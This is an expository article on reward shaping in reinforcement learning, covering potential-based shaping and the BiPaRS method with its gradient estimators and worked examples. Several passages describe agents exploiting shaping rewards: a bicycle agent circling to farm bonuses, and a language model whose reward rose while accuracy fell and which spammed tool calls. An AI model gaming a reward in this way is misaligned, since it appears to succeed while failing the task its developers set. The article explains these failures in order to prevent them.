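# Learned state-dependent weights for human-designed shaping rewards in reinforcement learning

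## Shaping rewards and why a designer's advice can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward defines the task, for example by giving a point for reaching a goal or a penalty for letting a pole fall over. In many tasks that reward comes so rarely that the agent learns slowly or not at all, so the designer adds further rewards for things that look like progress, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping can speed up learning a great deal if the designer is right about what progress looks like, but otherwise the agent may become very good at something other than the task.

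The true reward, written r, defines the task, and people ultimately judge the agent by it. Some papers call it the primary, environment or extrinsic reward. The shaping reward, written f, is extra reward that a designer supplies. A family of methods treats f as advice that may be wrong and learns from experience where to apply it.

### The basic quantities

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

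A policy π(a|s) is the agent's way of acting: the probability of each action in each state. In practice it is usually a neural network with parameters θ. Each run through the task yields a return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away adds about 0.7 percent of its value to the return G. The agent's objective is the expected return, J(θ) = E[G].

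The state-action value Q(s,a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Many algorithms improve the policy by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)]

The expectation is over the states the agent visits and the actions it picks there, with later visits discounted. In words, the agent tries actions, estimates how well each one turned out, and shifts probability toward those that turned out better.

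### What sparse rewards do to learning, and what f adds

The gradient formula shows why a sparse reward makes learning difficult. Suppose the agent earns a reward only at the goal, and reaching the goal takes 20 correct choices in a row, each from four actions. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. In every other attempt the return is zero, so the estimates of Q and the gradient are zero too. Even after a lucky success, the agent has to work out which of its actions led to the reward.

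Discounting also weakens the incentive to reach a distant goal. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the robot earns its highest reward per step by standing in the final zone of the track, so arriving earlier increases its return. At γ = 0.99, that incentive fades far from the finish, so the designers added a dense reward for riding forward, up to a threshold speed, to provide the learning signal over long distances.

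The simplest way to use a shaping reward is to add it at full strength everywhere:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s,a)

Naive addition simply adds the shaping reward f to the true reward. Because the return is a sum, the agent's Q splits into two parts, one from each reward, and the gradient follows their total. Where the true reward gives no signal yet, the gradient depends only on f. This is why designers add f, and also why a mistake in it matters most at the start of training.

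Cart-pole is a small standard test in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a sparse version with a true reward of −1 when the pole falls and zero at every other step. They added a shaping reward of 0.1 whenever the force on the cart had the same sign as the pole's angle, which encourages pushes that bring the pole back toward upright. This gives the agent feedback on every push, long before it can survive an episode.

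Few tasks are that transparent. Hu and colleagues point out that in the shooter game Doom, a designer has to put numbers on picking up objects, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition. The designer has no guide to what those numbers should be, and one who plays Doom badly may even get the signs wrong. In robotics, Jeon, Heim and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* that good shaping makes learning significantly faster, while naive rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour and make performance erratic.

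### Riding in circles

The field's standard example of bad shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Later papers on shaping report that when the agent received a bonus for progress toward the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus again on every lap.

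Some invented numbers show why a competent learner would do this. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for each step that brings the bicycle nearer to the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. Reaching the goal gives a true reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the goal is 20 steps away. Riding straight there returns about 2.6, of which 1.8 is bonus and 0.8 is the discounted reward for arriving. Riding in a loop forever returns about 5, because roughly half the steps bring the bicycle nearer to the goal. The loop has the higher return but earns no true reward, so more training would only make the agent better at circling.

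The trail-racing robot avoids this trap because its designers deliberately set the maximum reward per step lower for riding than for standing in the final zone. If they had done the reverse, riding around the track could have earned more reward than finishing. The behaviour of the whole system therefore depends on one comparison between hand-chosen constants, and a reward with a dozen terms contains many such comparisons.

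Versions of this problem now arise in language-model training. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning against a program that checks its output, such as a unit test or an exact-match comparison with the right answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a series of such projects run on one or a few graphics processors, and presents remedies in the order a developer comes to need them. Verma recommends adding partial credit when the reward stays at zero, then gating the reward on correctness when the model finds ways to raise a reward of several components without doing the task. In one example, the reward rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises developers who see this pattern to look first at the separate reward components and the model's actual behavior.

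The extra components had some value. Verma reports that training a search agent, a model that answers questions by querying a search tool, collapsed when the reward was the answer score alone but not when the reward had multiple components. Verma also reports that the agent spammed tool calls without rewards for behaviour. This is one practitioner's experience on small hardware, but it fits the general pattern that the same shaping reward helps in some circumstances and gets exploited in others. The correctness gate is a hand-written rule for when the designer's advice should count.

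### Paying for the means

The bicycle and the search agent may not be isolated blunders. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows, with a three-state example, that an agent need not do a task roughly as a person would, even when people reward the steps they would take themselves on the way to the goal.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an instrumental state with reward −1. From there, it can either stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The best policy always moves on to the goal, while the worst goes to the instrumental state and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

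A designer might add a small reward for the instrumental state because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues use a bonus that raises that state's reward to M/20. With illustrative values of M = 200 and ε = 1/100, a full round trip lasts 102 steps on average, and the policy that always moves on earns about 1.95 per step in true reward. Under the designer's reward, that policy earns about 2.06 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 10. An agent that optimises the designer's reward will therefore stay there forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

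A state's value is how much reward an optimal agent can expect from there on, measured against its long-run average. The general result is that if any fixed share of this value, however small, is mixed into the reward, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that is optimal for the mixture gets the worst possible true reward. The proof covers only this one environment and uses average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Marklund and colleagues are mainly interested in rewards that a system learns from human choices, though they remark that designers who write rewards by hand commonly shape them in this way.

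They name two properties that make an environment sensitive. Some states give high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states give low reward but lead to good things, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes. Their example therefore supports only the claim that rewarding a means can displace the end completely, even when the reward is small and the designer is right that the means leads to the end. They expect the same failure in many more complex environments with both properties, but they leave a general theorem to future work.

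### Shaping that cannot change the optimum

The agent on the bicycle profits from a loop because the bonus for approaching is never taken back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that removes such profits. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and pay for each transition from s to s' the discounted change in it:

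f(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding this reward leaves the optimal policies of the task unchanged, whatever Φ is. The reason is a cancellation. Along any path, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and the later intermediate terms. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows (in a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to zero at the end). That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every action's value in a state s therefore shifts by the same amount, from Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

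In the bicycle example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. Riding straight there and circling forever then collect the same total shaping reward, equal to the starting distance, so only the true reward distinguishes them. In the three-state example, the designer rewarded the agent for being in a state that leads to the goal. A potential instead rewards the agent for entering such a state and penalizes it for moving to one with lower potential, so the agent gains nothing by lingering.

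Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may make the optimal policy worse for some task, unless one assumes more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result by characterising all reward transformations that preserve optimal policies. Shaping rewards without the potential form can still be good advice, as the cart-pole bonus is. It lacks that form because its total depends on how the agent pushes, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

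The guarantee holds whether or not the advice is good. If Φ is the true optimal value of each state, the shaped reward is zero on average for the best action and negative for every other action, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would already act optimally. The theorem also holds if Φ is the negative of that value, but then, in a task with a single reward at the goal, the shaping gives the largest rewards for steps toward the worst states. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the agent has to learn it against the advice, and in practice training stops after a finite time, often when the agent is still far from optimal.

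A designer's advice also may not take the form of a potential. A rule such as "shoot when an enemy is near" concerns actions, and turning it into a function Φ over states can be hard or impossible. Hu and colleagues list several extensions: potentials over state-action pairs, potentials that change with time, and a method that learns an auxiliary value function to convert any given reward into a potential. The original theorem covers a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of shaping that changes during training, treats as an open question how fast such a signal can change without destabilizing the learner. None of these extensions separates good advice from bad. Hu and colleagues object that they focus on generating shaping rewards and usually assume that the rewards are helpful throughout.

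A designer who distrusts f could fade it out during training, but that would weaken its good and bad parts alike. The Doom player's reward for picking things up may help when health is low but distract the player in the middle of a fight. Hu and colleagues therefore take f as given, without assuming it is good, and multiply it by a learned weight that depends on the state. The theorem then no longer applies, because neighbouring terms don't cancel when their weights differ, and even a potential-based f can change which policy is optimal. The weights must therefore be judged by the true reward alone.

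## The two-level problem: choosing weights by their effect on the true reward

Hu and colleagues named their method BiPaRS, for bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping. It replaces naive addition with a weighted sum:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a) · f(s,a)

The shaping weight z(s,a) can be any real number. A function with adjustable parameters φ, such as a neural network, computes it for each state-action pair (φ is unrelated to the potential Φ). A weight of 1 gives naive addition, a weight of 0 switches the shaping reward off, and a negative weight inverts it, so a bonus becomes a penalty. If the designer supplies several shaping rewards, z has one entry for each.

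The method nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and trains the policy parameters θ to maximise the discounted sum of r̃. The outer loop chooses φ so that the resulting policy earns as much true reward as possible:

maximise over φ: J(φ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] for the policy with parameters θ*(φ)

where θ*(φ) maximises E[r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + γ²r̃₂ + …]

The weights affect the true reward only through the policy trained with them, so Hu and colleagues score them by the true reward that policy earns. This outer objective leaves out the shaping reward. A policy that rides a bicycle in circles forever scores zero, however much shaping reward it collects.

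A hypothetical task with one decision shows how the two levels interact. Action A earns a true reward of 1 and action B earns 0, but the designer has mistakenly given B a shaping reward of 2 and A none. If the shaping weight is z, the inner loop optimizes a total reward of 1 for A and 2z for B. Under naive addition (z = 1), B's total is 2, so the agent picks B and the outer loop records a true reward of 0. With any weight below one half, the agent picks A and the outer loop records 1.

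### The outer gradient

To improve the weights step by step, the outer loop needs the direction in which a small change of φ raises J. Hu and colleagues prove that

∇φ J = E[∇φ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a)]

where Q comes from the true reward alone. The formula looks like the ordinary policy gradient, except that the derivative is with respect to the weight parameters φ instead of the policy parameters θ.

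The proof closely follows the ordinary one. The value of a state is the average of Q over the actions that the policy might take there. Changing φ can alter this average through the action probabilities or through Q. But Q is the immediate true reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and neither the true reward nor the transition probabilities depend on φ, so Q can change only through the value of the next state. The same argument applies to that value. Repeating it leaves only the changes in action probabilities, each multiplied by Q and added up over all the states the agent visits.

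Besides bounded rewards, the theorem requires a policy that changes smoothly with φ, and solving the inner loop exactly may not produce one. In the one-decision task, the agent's choice jumps from A to B as z passes one half. The derivative with respect to z is zero everywhere else, so an outer loop that starts at z = 1 has no gradient to lower the weight.

Policies that keep some randomness don't have this problem. Suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's modified reward. It then picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(2z−1)), which is 0.27 at z = 1, 0.73 at z = 0 and 0.95 at z = −1. The derivative of this probability with respect to z is about −0.39 at z = 1, so the outer loop lowers the weight. The derivative is still negative at z = 0, because a penalty on B makes the agent choose A even more often, so the same gradient that switches the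 shaping reward off can also invert it.

The term ∇φ log π(a|s) is hard to compute. An agent can estimate Q by running its policy and adding up true rewards, and standard software computes the derivative of log π with respect to θ. But φ affects the policy only through the rewards that the agent trained on, so the derivative with respect to φ measures how the trained policy would have differed if the weights had been slightly different. There is a formula for this in the one-decision task, but not for a network trained over millions of steps. Hu and colleagues state that the term cannot be computed directly and propose three approximations.

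The algorithm alternates between updating the policy parameters θ and the weight parameters φ, and the two updates maximise different functions. It therefore differs from coordinate descent, which improves a single function by changing one group of variables while holding the others fixed, although a referee who reviewed the paper by Hu and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS suspected that the two were the same. If the policy stayed fixed, changing the weights would not alter the true reward, so the outer loop can learn only from how the weights affect training.

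### From optimal rewards to learned weights

The idea of judging a reward by what it leads an agent to achieve predates BiPaRS. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took it from evolution. They start with a fitness function that scores an agent's whole history in an environment. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

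In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many produced higher fitness than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, within a fairly narrow range of good values. With some other rewards, the agent avoided thirst far more of the time but ate too little. A designer could therefore have guessed correctly that drinking should be rewarded and still got a poor result by choosing the wrong weight.

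Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave a longer account of this framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They concluded that rewards for the goal itself and rewards for behaviour that helps to reach it differ only in how directly the behaviour leads to success, and that no sharp computational line separates them.

Trying thousands of rewards one by one does not scale. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced this search with gradient ascent. An agent's planning procedure converts a reward function into behaviour, so the parameters of the reward are indirectly parameters of the policy. The gradient therefore has two factors, the effect of the policy on the designer's return, which standard methods estimate, and the effect of the reward on the policy. The second factor is the one that is hard to compute in BiPaRS. Sorg and colleagues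 could compute it by differentiating through their agents' planning, which looked a fixed number of steps ahead using a model of the environment.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied the idea to agents that learn a policy from experience. A second network produces an "intrinsic" reward for each state and action. The policy trains on the true reward plus a small multiple of the intrinsic one, while the second network trains on the true reward alone. This improved performance on most of the Atari games and simulated robots tested.

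BiPaRS has the same two-level structure, with z · f in place of the intrinsic reward. Here the designer supplies f, and the algorithm only has to learn how much weight to give it. A weight that starts at 1 passes f to the agent unchanged from the first step, whereas an untrained intrinsic-reward network produces more or less arbitrary numbers. Hu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that learned a single weight for each of several shaping rewards, assumed that all of them were helpful, and required the weights to sum to one. With only one shaping reward, that constraint would fix the weight at 1, which is the same as naive addition.

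### What an exact solution guarantees

Suppose both loops could solve their problems exactly, and the weight function can output zero everywhere. Setting every weight to zero is the same as training on the true reward alone, so the policy trained with the optimal weights earns at least as much true reward as one trained without shaping.

With z = 0, an exact inner loop already finds the best policy the network can represent, so no other weighting can lead to a better one. In the idealised problem, shaping therefore neither harms nor helps, and it can be useful only because real training is limited. Zheng and colleagues argue for changing the reward because an agent with limited memory, capacity or data won't reach the optimal policy anyway, and a reward with a different optimum may lead it to a policy the designer prefers. Sorg (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Optimal Reward Problem*.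 The rules of potential-based shaping take account of the environment and the designer's reward but generally not of the agent, and for some agents even the best potential-based reward is worse than a freely chosen one.

The guarantee also depends on how the inner loop breaks ties. In the one-decision task, both actions have a modified reward of 1 at z = 0.5. If the outer loop scores this weight as though the agent will pick A, it rates z = 0.5 as highly as z = 0, but the agent might learn to pick B. Ties are harmless at z = 0 because the modified reward equals the true reward, so policies that tie on one also tie on the other. A sound outer loop therefore has to score the policy the agent actually learned.

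Ties among the weights matter more when the goal is to switch off misleading shaping. In that task, every weight below one half gets the same top score. At z = 0.4 the wrong action still carries a bonus of 0.8, but lowering the weight further wouldn't improve the score. An exact solution can therefore keep part of a misleading bonus as long as the bonus doesn't change the final policy, so a positive learned weight doesn't show that the shaping reward is helpful.

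The stated objective also does not measure learning speed. A weighting that produces the best policy after a thousand episodes scores the same as one that needs a million, although designers add shaping to speed up learning. The fitness score that Singh and colleagues used did count every step of the agent's life, so slow learning lowered it. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), a successor to the work of Zheng and colleagues, also accounts for a learned reward's long-term effect on learning.

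The algorithms of Hu and colleagues update φ after each round of policy training instead of waiting for the policy to converge. Learning speed therefore matters again to some extent, because the updates favor weightings that soon improve the true reward. Updating early also means that the algorithms do not solve the exact problem in the formula, and the z = 0 guarantee does not carry over to them.

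### How far the weights can depart from the advice

It is tempting to think of a shaping weight as a volume control that can make the designer's advice louder or quieter. With a separate weight for each state and action it can do much more than that. Let g(s,a) be any reward function whatsoever. Wherever f is not zero, the weight

z(s,a) = (g(s,a) − r(s,a)) / f(s,a)

turns the modified reward r̃ into exactly g.

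A theorem by Sorg and colleagues shows how much power over behaviour this gives. Pick any table of scores C(s,a) and define the reward

R(s,a) = C(s,a) − γ · E[max over a′ of C(s′,a′)]

With this reward, C satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which defines how an optimal agent values each action. An agent that plans perfectly will therefore rank its actions by C. Since C was arbitrary, a suitable reward can lead such an agent to any policy. If f is nonzero everywhere, a suitable set of weights can do the same.

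The designer's advice then sets only a starting point and a scale, and doesn't limit what the agent can end up doing. Hu and colleagues start their weights at 1, so training begins with naive addition. The scale matters because a change of 1 in the weight changes the reward by f. Where f is 0.001, the weight has to change by 1,000 to change the reward by 1. In practice, the weights vary less freely than this argument requires, because a neural network tends to give similar states similar weights.

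The initial weights can matter a lot in tasks with sparse rewards. Until the agent first receives a true reward, the outer gradient is zero, just as the ordinary policy gradient would be without shaping. The weights therefore stay at their initial values while the policy keeps training on the shaping reward at full strength.

Where f is zero, the weight has no effect. In the cart-pole task, a push against the direction in which the pole leans gets no shaping reward, whatever the weight. This matters little when there are only two possible pushes, because raising or lowering the reward for one of them is enough to decide which the agent prefers. But if f is a bonus that applies in only a few states, such as a bonus for picking up an object, the weights have no direct influence in the other states.

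Hu and colleagues also use more restricted weights, z(s), that depend only on the state. Suppose a robot can go left, stay or go right, with shaping rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A positive z(s) favours left and a negative one favours right, but no value of z(s) makes staying the most rewarded action. Action-dependent weights of −1 for left and 1 for right do, because they change the shaping rewards to −1, 0 and −1. A state-dependent weight can only preserve, reverse or, at zero, erase the designer's ranking of actions. This keeps more of the designer's advice intact, which helps if the designer ranked the actions correctly but misjudged in which states the ranking applies.

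Because z(s,a) can vary freely, a NeurIPS referee questioned what f contributes. The referee asked Hu and colleagues to set f = 1 everywhere and start the weights at zero, so that the weights would have to learn the whole shaping reward. Comparing that with the full method would show how much the human advice helps. Hu and colleagues responded with an experiment that, as the referee read it, started the weights at zero but kept the informative f, which leaves the question open.

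### The dispute over policy invariance

Another referee raised a more basic objection: BiPaRS lacks policy invariance, potential-based shaping's guarantee that optimal policies stay unchanged. BiPaRS instead relies on the outer loop to preserve them, which the referee said gives "only asymptotic guarantee under good enough learning". The referee accepted that an ideal solution would recover the original optimal policy, but saw too little support for adding a second level to deep reinforcement learning, which is already a hard optimisation problem.

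In a reply partly quoted in the reviews, Hu and colleagues argued that when a network has to approximate the policy, getting good behaviour out of the designer's advice "seems more important than just keeping policy invariant". The objector called this debatable, because designers try hard to make the true reward match their goals and a good policy found without invariance owes more to luck. A referee who favoured the paper still found the method's lack of policy invariance problematic.

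The objector is right about the guarantee. With a fixed potential, the agent always trains toward the correct optimum, however poor its estimates are. With learned weights, the target is correct only after the outer loop has found suitable weights, which isn't guaranteed. The remark about luck seems too strong, though, because the outer loop adjusts the weights based on the true reward it measures. Invariance also doesn't rule out harm during training. Bahrpeyma cites later work that found settings in which potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance.

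A method could in principle have both properties. Bahrpeyma finds no formal conflict between them, but also no method among those surveyed that selects shaping by its effect on performance and keeps it in an invariant form. One obvious construction would put the weight inside the potential:

f(s,a,s′) = γw(s′)Φ(s′) − w(s)Φ(s)

The product wΦ is a potential, so any fixed w leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If w changes during training, preserving them requires the newer weight in the next-state term of the shaping reward and the older weight in the current-state term. With this form of shaping, an inner loop solved exactly would produce an optimal policy under every weighting, so the outer objective would be flat. The outer loop could learn only from differences between policies that are not yet fully trained.

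Such a construction would also need advice in the form of a potential. Hu and colleagues compared BiPaRS with dynamic potential-based advice, the existing method for converting any reward into a potential. The objecting referee pointed out that other researchers had already disproved the claim that this method is policy invariant. Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy, and that the correction needed to restore invariance removed much of the method's practical benefit.

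## Estimating the weight gradient from policy updates

The difficult factor in the outer gradient of BiPaRS is ∇φ log π(a|s). Measuring it by retraining the policy with slightly different weights and comparing the results would take a separate training run for each parameter of the weight network, of which there may be hundreds, at every step of the outer loop. Hu and colleagues propose three estimators that work from a single training run: explicit mapping, meta-gradient learning and incremental meta-gradient learning.

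The earlier one-decision task is small enough to check them by hand. Action A still earns a true reward of 1 and B earns 0, but the misleading shaping reward for B is now 1 instead of 2. The policy has a single parameter θ and picks A with probability p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its expected modified reward is p + (1−p)z, which changes with θ at the rate p(1−p)(1−z). One policy update with step size α therefore gives

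θ′ = θ + α · p(1−p)(1−z)

Suppose θ = 0, z = 2 and α = 1. The weighted bonus for B is larger than the true reward for A, so the update lowers θ to −0.25, and the probability of A falls from 0.5 to about 0.438. With a weight of 1.9, the update would have given θ′ = −0.225 and a probability of about 0.444. The expected true reward in this task is just the probability of A, so lowering the weight by 0.1 would have raised the expected reward by about 0.006. The slope of the expected true reward with respect to the weight is therefore about −0.062, and a good estimator should recover that number, or at least its sign.

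### Explicit mapping

Explicit mapping gives the policy an extra input. Besides the state s, the network receives the shaping weight z(s) that currently applies there, or a list of weights if they differ by action. The policy becomes π(a|s,z), and the chain rule gives

∇φ J ≈ E[∇z log π(a|s,z) · ∇φ z(s) · Q(s,a)]

Standard software can compute both derivatives. Hu and colleagues describe the computation as O(m), so it grows in proportion to m, the number of weight parameters. This excludes the backward pass through the policy network, which any policy-gradient method requires.

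With the extra input, φ affects the policy through both the network's input and the rewards used to train it. Explicit mapping differentiates through the input and ignores the effect on training. It therefore works only if changing the weight at the input changes the policy roughly as training with that weight would have.

Hu and colleagues justify the extra input by noting that a given weight function assigns each state exactly one weight, so the enlarged task is equivalent to the original. But for the same reason, it adds no information beyond the state. A network could learn a good policy without using the extra input, and the estimated gradient would then be zero.

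The estimate can also have the wrong sign. Let the policy in the small task pick A with probability σ(θ + κz), where κ is the policy's sensitivity to the weight z and both parameters start at 0. At z = 2, one update moves κ to −0.5, so explicit mapping correctly lowers the weight. At z = 0.5, the update moves κ to about +0.06, so explicit mapping raises the weight, although training with a lower weight would have produced a better policy. The network was trained on only one weight, so that input stayed constant while A became more likely. If it had trained on many weights above and below 1, it could have learned to pick A more often when the weight is low and B more often when it is high, which would give κ the right sign.

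In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) use a similar extra input for another purpose. They tune settings such as the discount factor while an agent trains, and feed those settings to its networks so that the policy and value estimates stay current when the settings change. However, they compute the gradient through the policy update rather than through this input.

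### Differentiating one policy update

Meta-gradient learning follows the route through training. The weights change the modified rewards, which change the policy update, which changes the true reward. Let g(s,a) stand for ∇θ log π(a|s) and Q̃(s,a) for the value of an action under the modified reward. An update from N sampled state-action pairs is

θ′ = θ + α Σᵢ g(sᵢ,aᵢ) · Q̃(sᵢ,aᵢ)

Hu and colleagues treat the starting parameters θ as constant, so φ enters only through Q̃. They then replace Q̃ with the sampled return, a discounted sum of r + z · f. The true rewards in that sum do not depend on φ and drop out of the derivative:

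∇φ θ′ ≈ α Σᵢ g(sᵢ,aᵢ) · Σₜ γᵗ · f(sₜ,aₜ) · ∇φ z(sₜ,aₜ)

The inner sum runs over the steps from sample i onward, so the gradient for a weight includes a term for every earlier action whose return included that weight's bonus, discounted by the number of steps between the action and the bonus. The outer gradient is the product of ∇φθ′ and the ordinary policy gradient of the true reward at θ′.

In the small task, θ′ changes with z at the rate −αp(1−p) = −0.25. The true reward changes with θ′ at the rate p′(1−p′) ≈ 0.246, where p′ is the probability of A after the update. The product of these rates, −0.062, matches the slope found by comparing two weights.

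∇φθ′ is a matrix with a row for each of the n policy parameters and a column for each of the m weight parameters. Building it from N samples would take O(Nnm) operations. Hu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying in a different order. For each sample, they first multiply the gradient of the true reward at θ′ by g(sᵢ,aᵢ), which gives a single number, and then scale the derivatives of the weights by that number. This takes O(N(n+m)) operations. With 10,000 policy parameters and 500 weight parameters, the work per sample falls from about 5 million operations to about 10,500.

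That number is positive if making action aᵢ more likely moves the policy parameters in a direction that raises the true reward. The estimator gives more weight to positive shaping rewards that followed aᵢ when the number is positive, and less when it is negative.

Meta-gradient learning accounts for only one policy update, so it omits how earlier weights helped to produce θ and what the policy will learn later. If a shaping reward lowers the true reward at first but raises it many updates later, this estimator will reduce that shaping reward's weight.

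Deterministic policies need a further approximation. Their update uses the derivative of Q̃ with respect to the action, which a sampled return does not supply. Hu and colleagues therefore borrow from explicit mapping and make z(s) an input to the Q̃ network. The resulting estimate includes the effect on Q̃ of the weight in the current state but not of the weights in later states.

Developers of language models now use the same one-step idea. *AMFT* (2025) describes a method that learns to balance imitation of examples against reinforcement learning. It needs three gradient calculations, two of which the main policy update already requires. *MetaOPD* (2026) trains a network to weight individual tokens while a student model learns from a teacher. It makes a trial update of the student, measures the loss on validation data, adjusts the weighting network and then makes the real update. BiPaRS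 makes no trial update, so its outer loop corrects the weights after the policy has already trained on them, and the correction only helps from the next round on.

### Two runs per round

A round of BiPaRS goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and score its steps with the modified reward.
2. Update the estimate of Q̃ from these samples, then update the policy from θ to θ′. With either meta-gradient method, also compute the derivative of θ′ with respect to φ.
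3. Run the new policy and score its steps with the true reward alone.
4. Update a separate estimate of Q from the new samples.
5. Use Q and the chosen estimator to update the weights, then start the next round from θ′.

Step 3 needs a new run because the outer loop evaluates the policy that the weights produced, while the samples from step 1 come from the policy before the update. If both runs are equally long, the algorithm needs twice as many environment steps per policy update as ordinary training. This is a drawback for a method meant to speed up learning, especially on a physical robot.

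Zheng and colleagues, whose method for learning intrinsic rewards uses the same chain rule, avoid some of this work by reusing the first run for the outer step. They correct for the change of policy by importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. In the small task, this ratio is 0.438/0.5 ≈ 0.88 for a sample of A and about 1.12 for a sample of B. The ratios vary widely when the two policies differ a lot.

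Another option is to use each run twice. The algorithm in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) uses the batch collected with the updated policy to evaluate the last update and then to make the next one. BiPaRS could do the same, since a robot moves the same way whichever reward is recorded, and the software can compute the modified reward afterwards. The published version of BiPaRS, however, collects new samples for each step. This problem does not arise when an agent learns only from stored data. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the same kind of one-step gradient, also with the starting parameters held fixed, and takes a second batch from the dataset.

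The published formulas also describe a simpler update than the one in the experiments. Hu and colleagues train their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. After every 20,000 environment steps, they run 50 optimization epochs with the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter. The formula for θ′ covers one plain gradient step, without PPO's limit or Adam's rescaling. *MetaOPD* also differentiates through gradient clipping and the optimizer's running averages, so a more exact treatment is possible, at least for a single update.

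### Carrying the derivative forward

The starting parameters θ are not really constant. They result from earlier updates, and those updates used earlier versions of the weights. Incremental meta-gradient learning keeps track of this dependence in a table h, which starts at zero and approximates ∇φθ. After each policy update it becomes

h′ = (I + α Σᵢ Q̃(sᵢ,aᵢ) · ∇θ g(sᵢ,aᵢ)) · h + α Σᵢ g(sᵢ,aᵢ) · ∇φ Q̃(sᵢ,aᵢ)

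The last term is the one-step estimate from meta-gradient learning. The term before it carries over the effect of earlier updates. The identity matrix I leaves h unchanged, and the sum beside it corrects for the fact that a policy with slightly different parameters would have made a slightly different update.

The two methods give different estimates in a second round of the small task. If the outer step size is also 1, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.94, and another policy update lowers the probability of A to 0.382. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimated slope is now −0.058 with meta-gradient learning and −0.095 with the incremental version. The incremental estimate is about 1.6 times as large because it also includes the weight's effect in the first round.

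The correction involves the Hessian, the n-by-n table of second derivatives. Hu and colleagues give its computational complexity as O(Nn³). A policy with 30,000 parameters has a Hessian with 900 million entries. The table h is also large, and because the algorithm has to carry it from round to round, it can't use the reordering that reduces computation in meta-gradient learning.

Hu and colleagues suggest three shortcuts: use a small policy network, approximate the second derivatives by products of first derivatives, or drop the Hessian term. The product approximation would be exact on average over the policy's own actions if every action counted equally, but here Q̃ weights them. For Humanoid, the largest of their simulated robots, they shrank the policy to two layers of 32 units and dropped the Hessian term. In the small task, dropping it changes the second-round slope from −0.095 to −0.117,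 making it almost a quarter steeper, but that task has only one parameter, so the result is weak evidence about a network with thousands.

Without the Hessian, h is just a running sum of one-step estimates. Xu and colleagues use this form with a decay factor μ between 0 and 1:

h′ = μh + (the one-step estimate)

With μ = 0 this is meta-gradient learning, and with μ = 1 it is the Humanoid version of the incremental method. Xu and colleagues add the decay because the derivation assumes the learned settings stay fixed, but in practice they keep changing. They write that μ = 0 "may often be sufficient".

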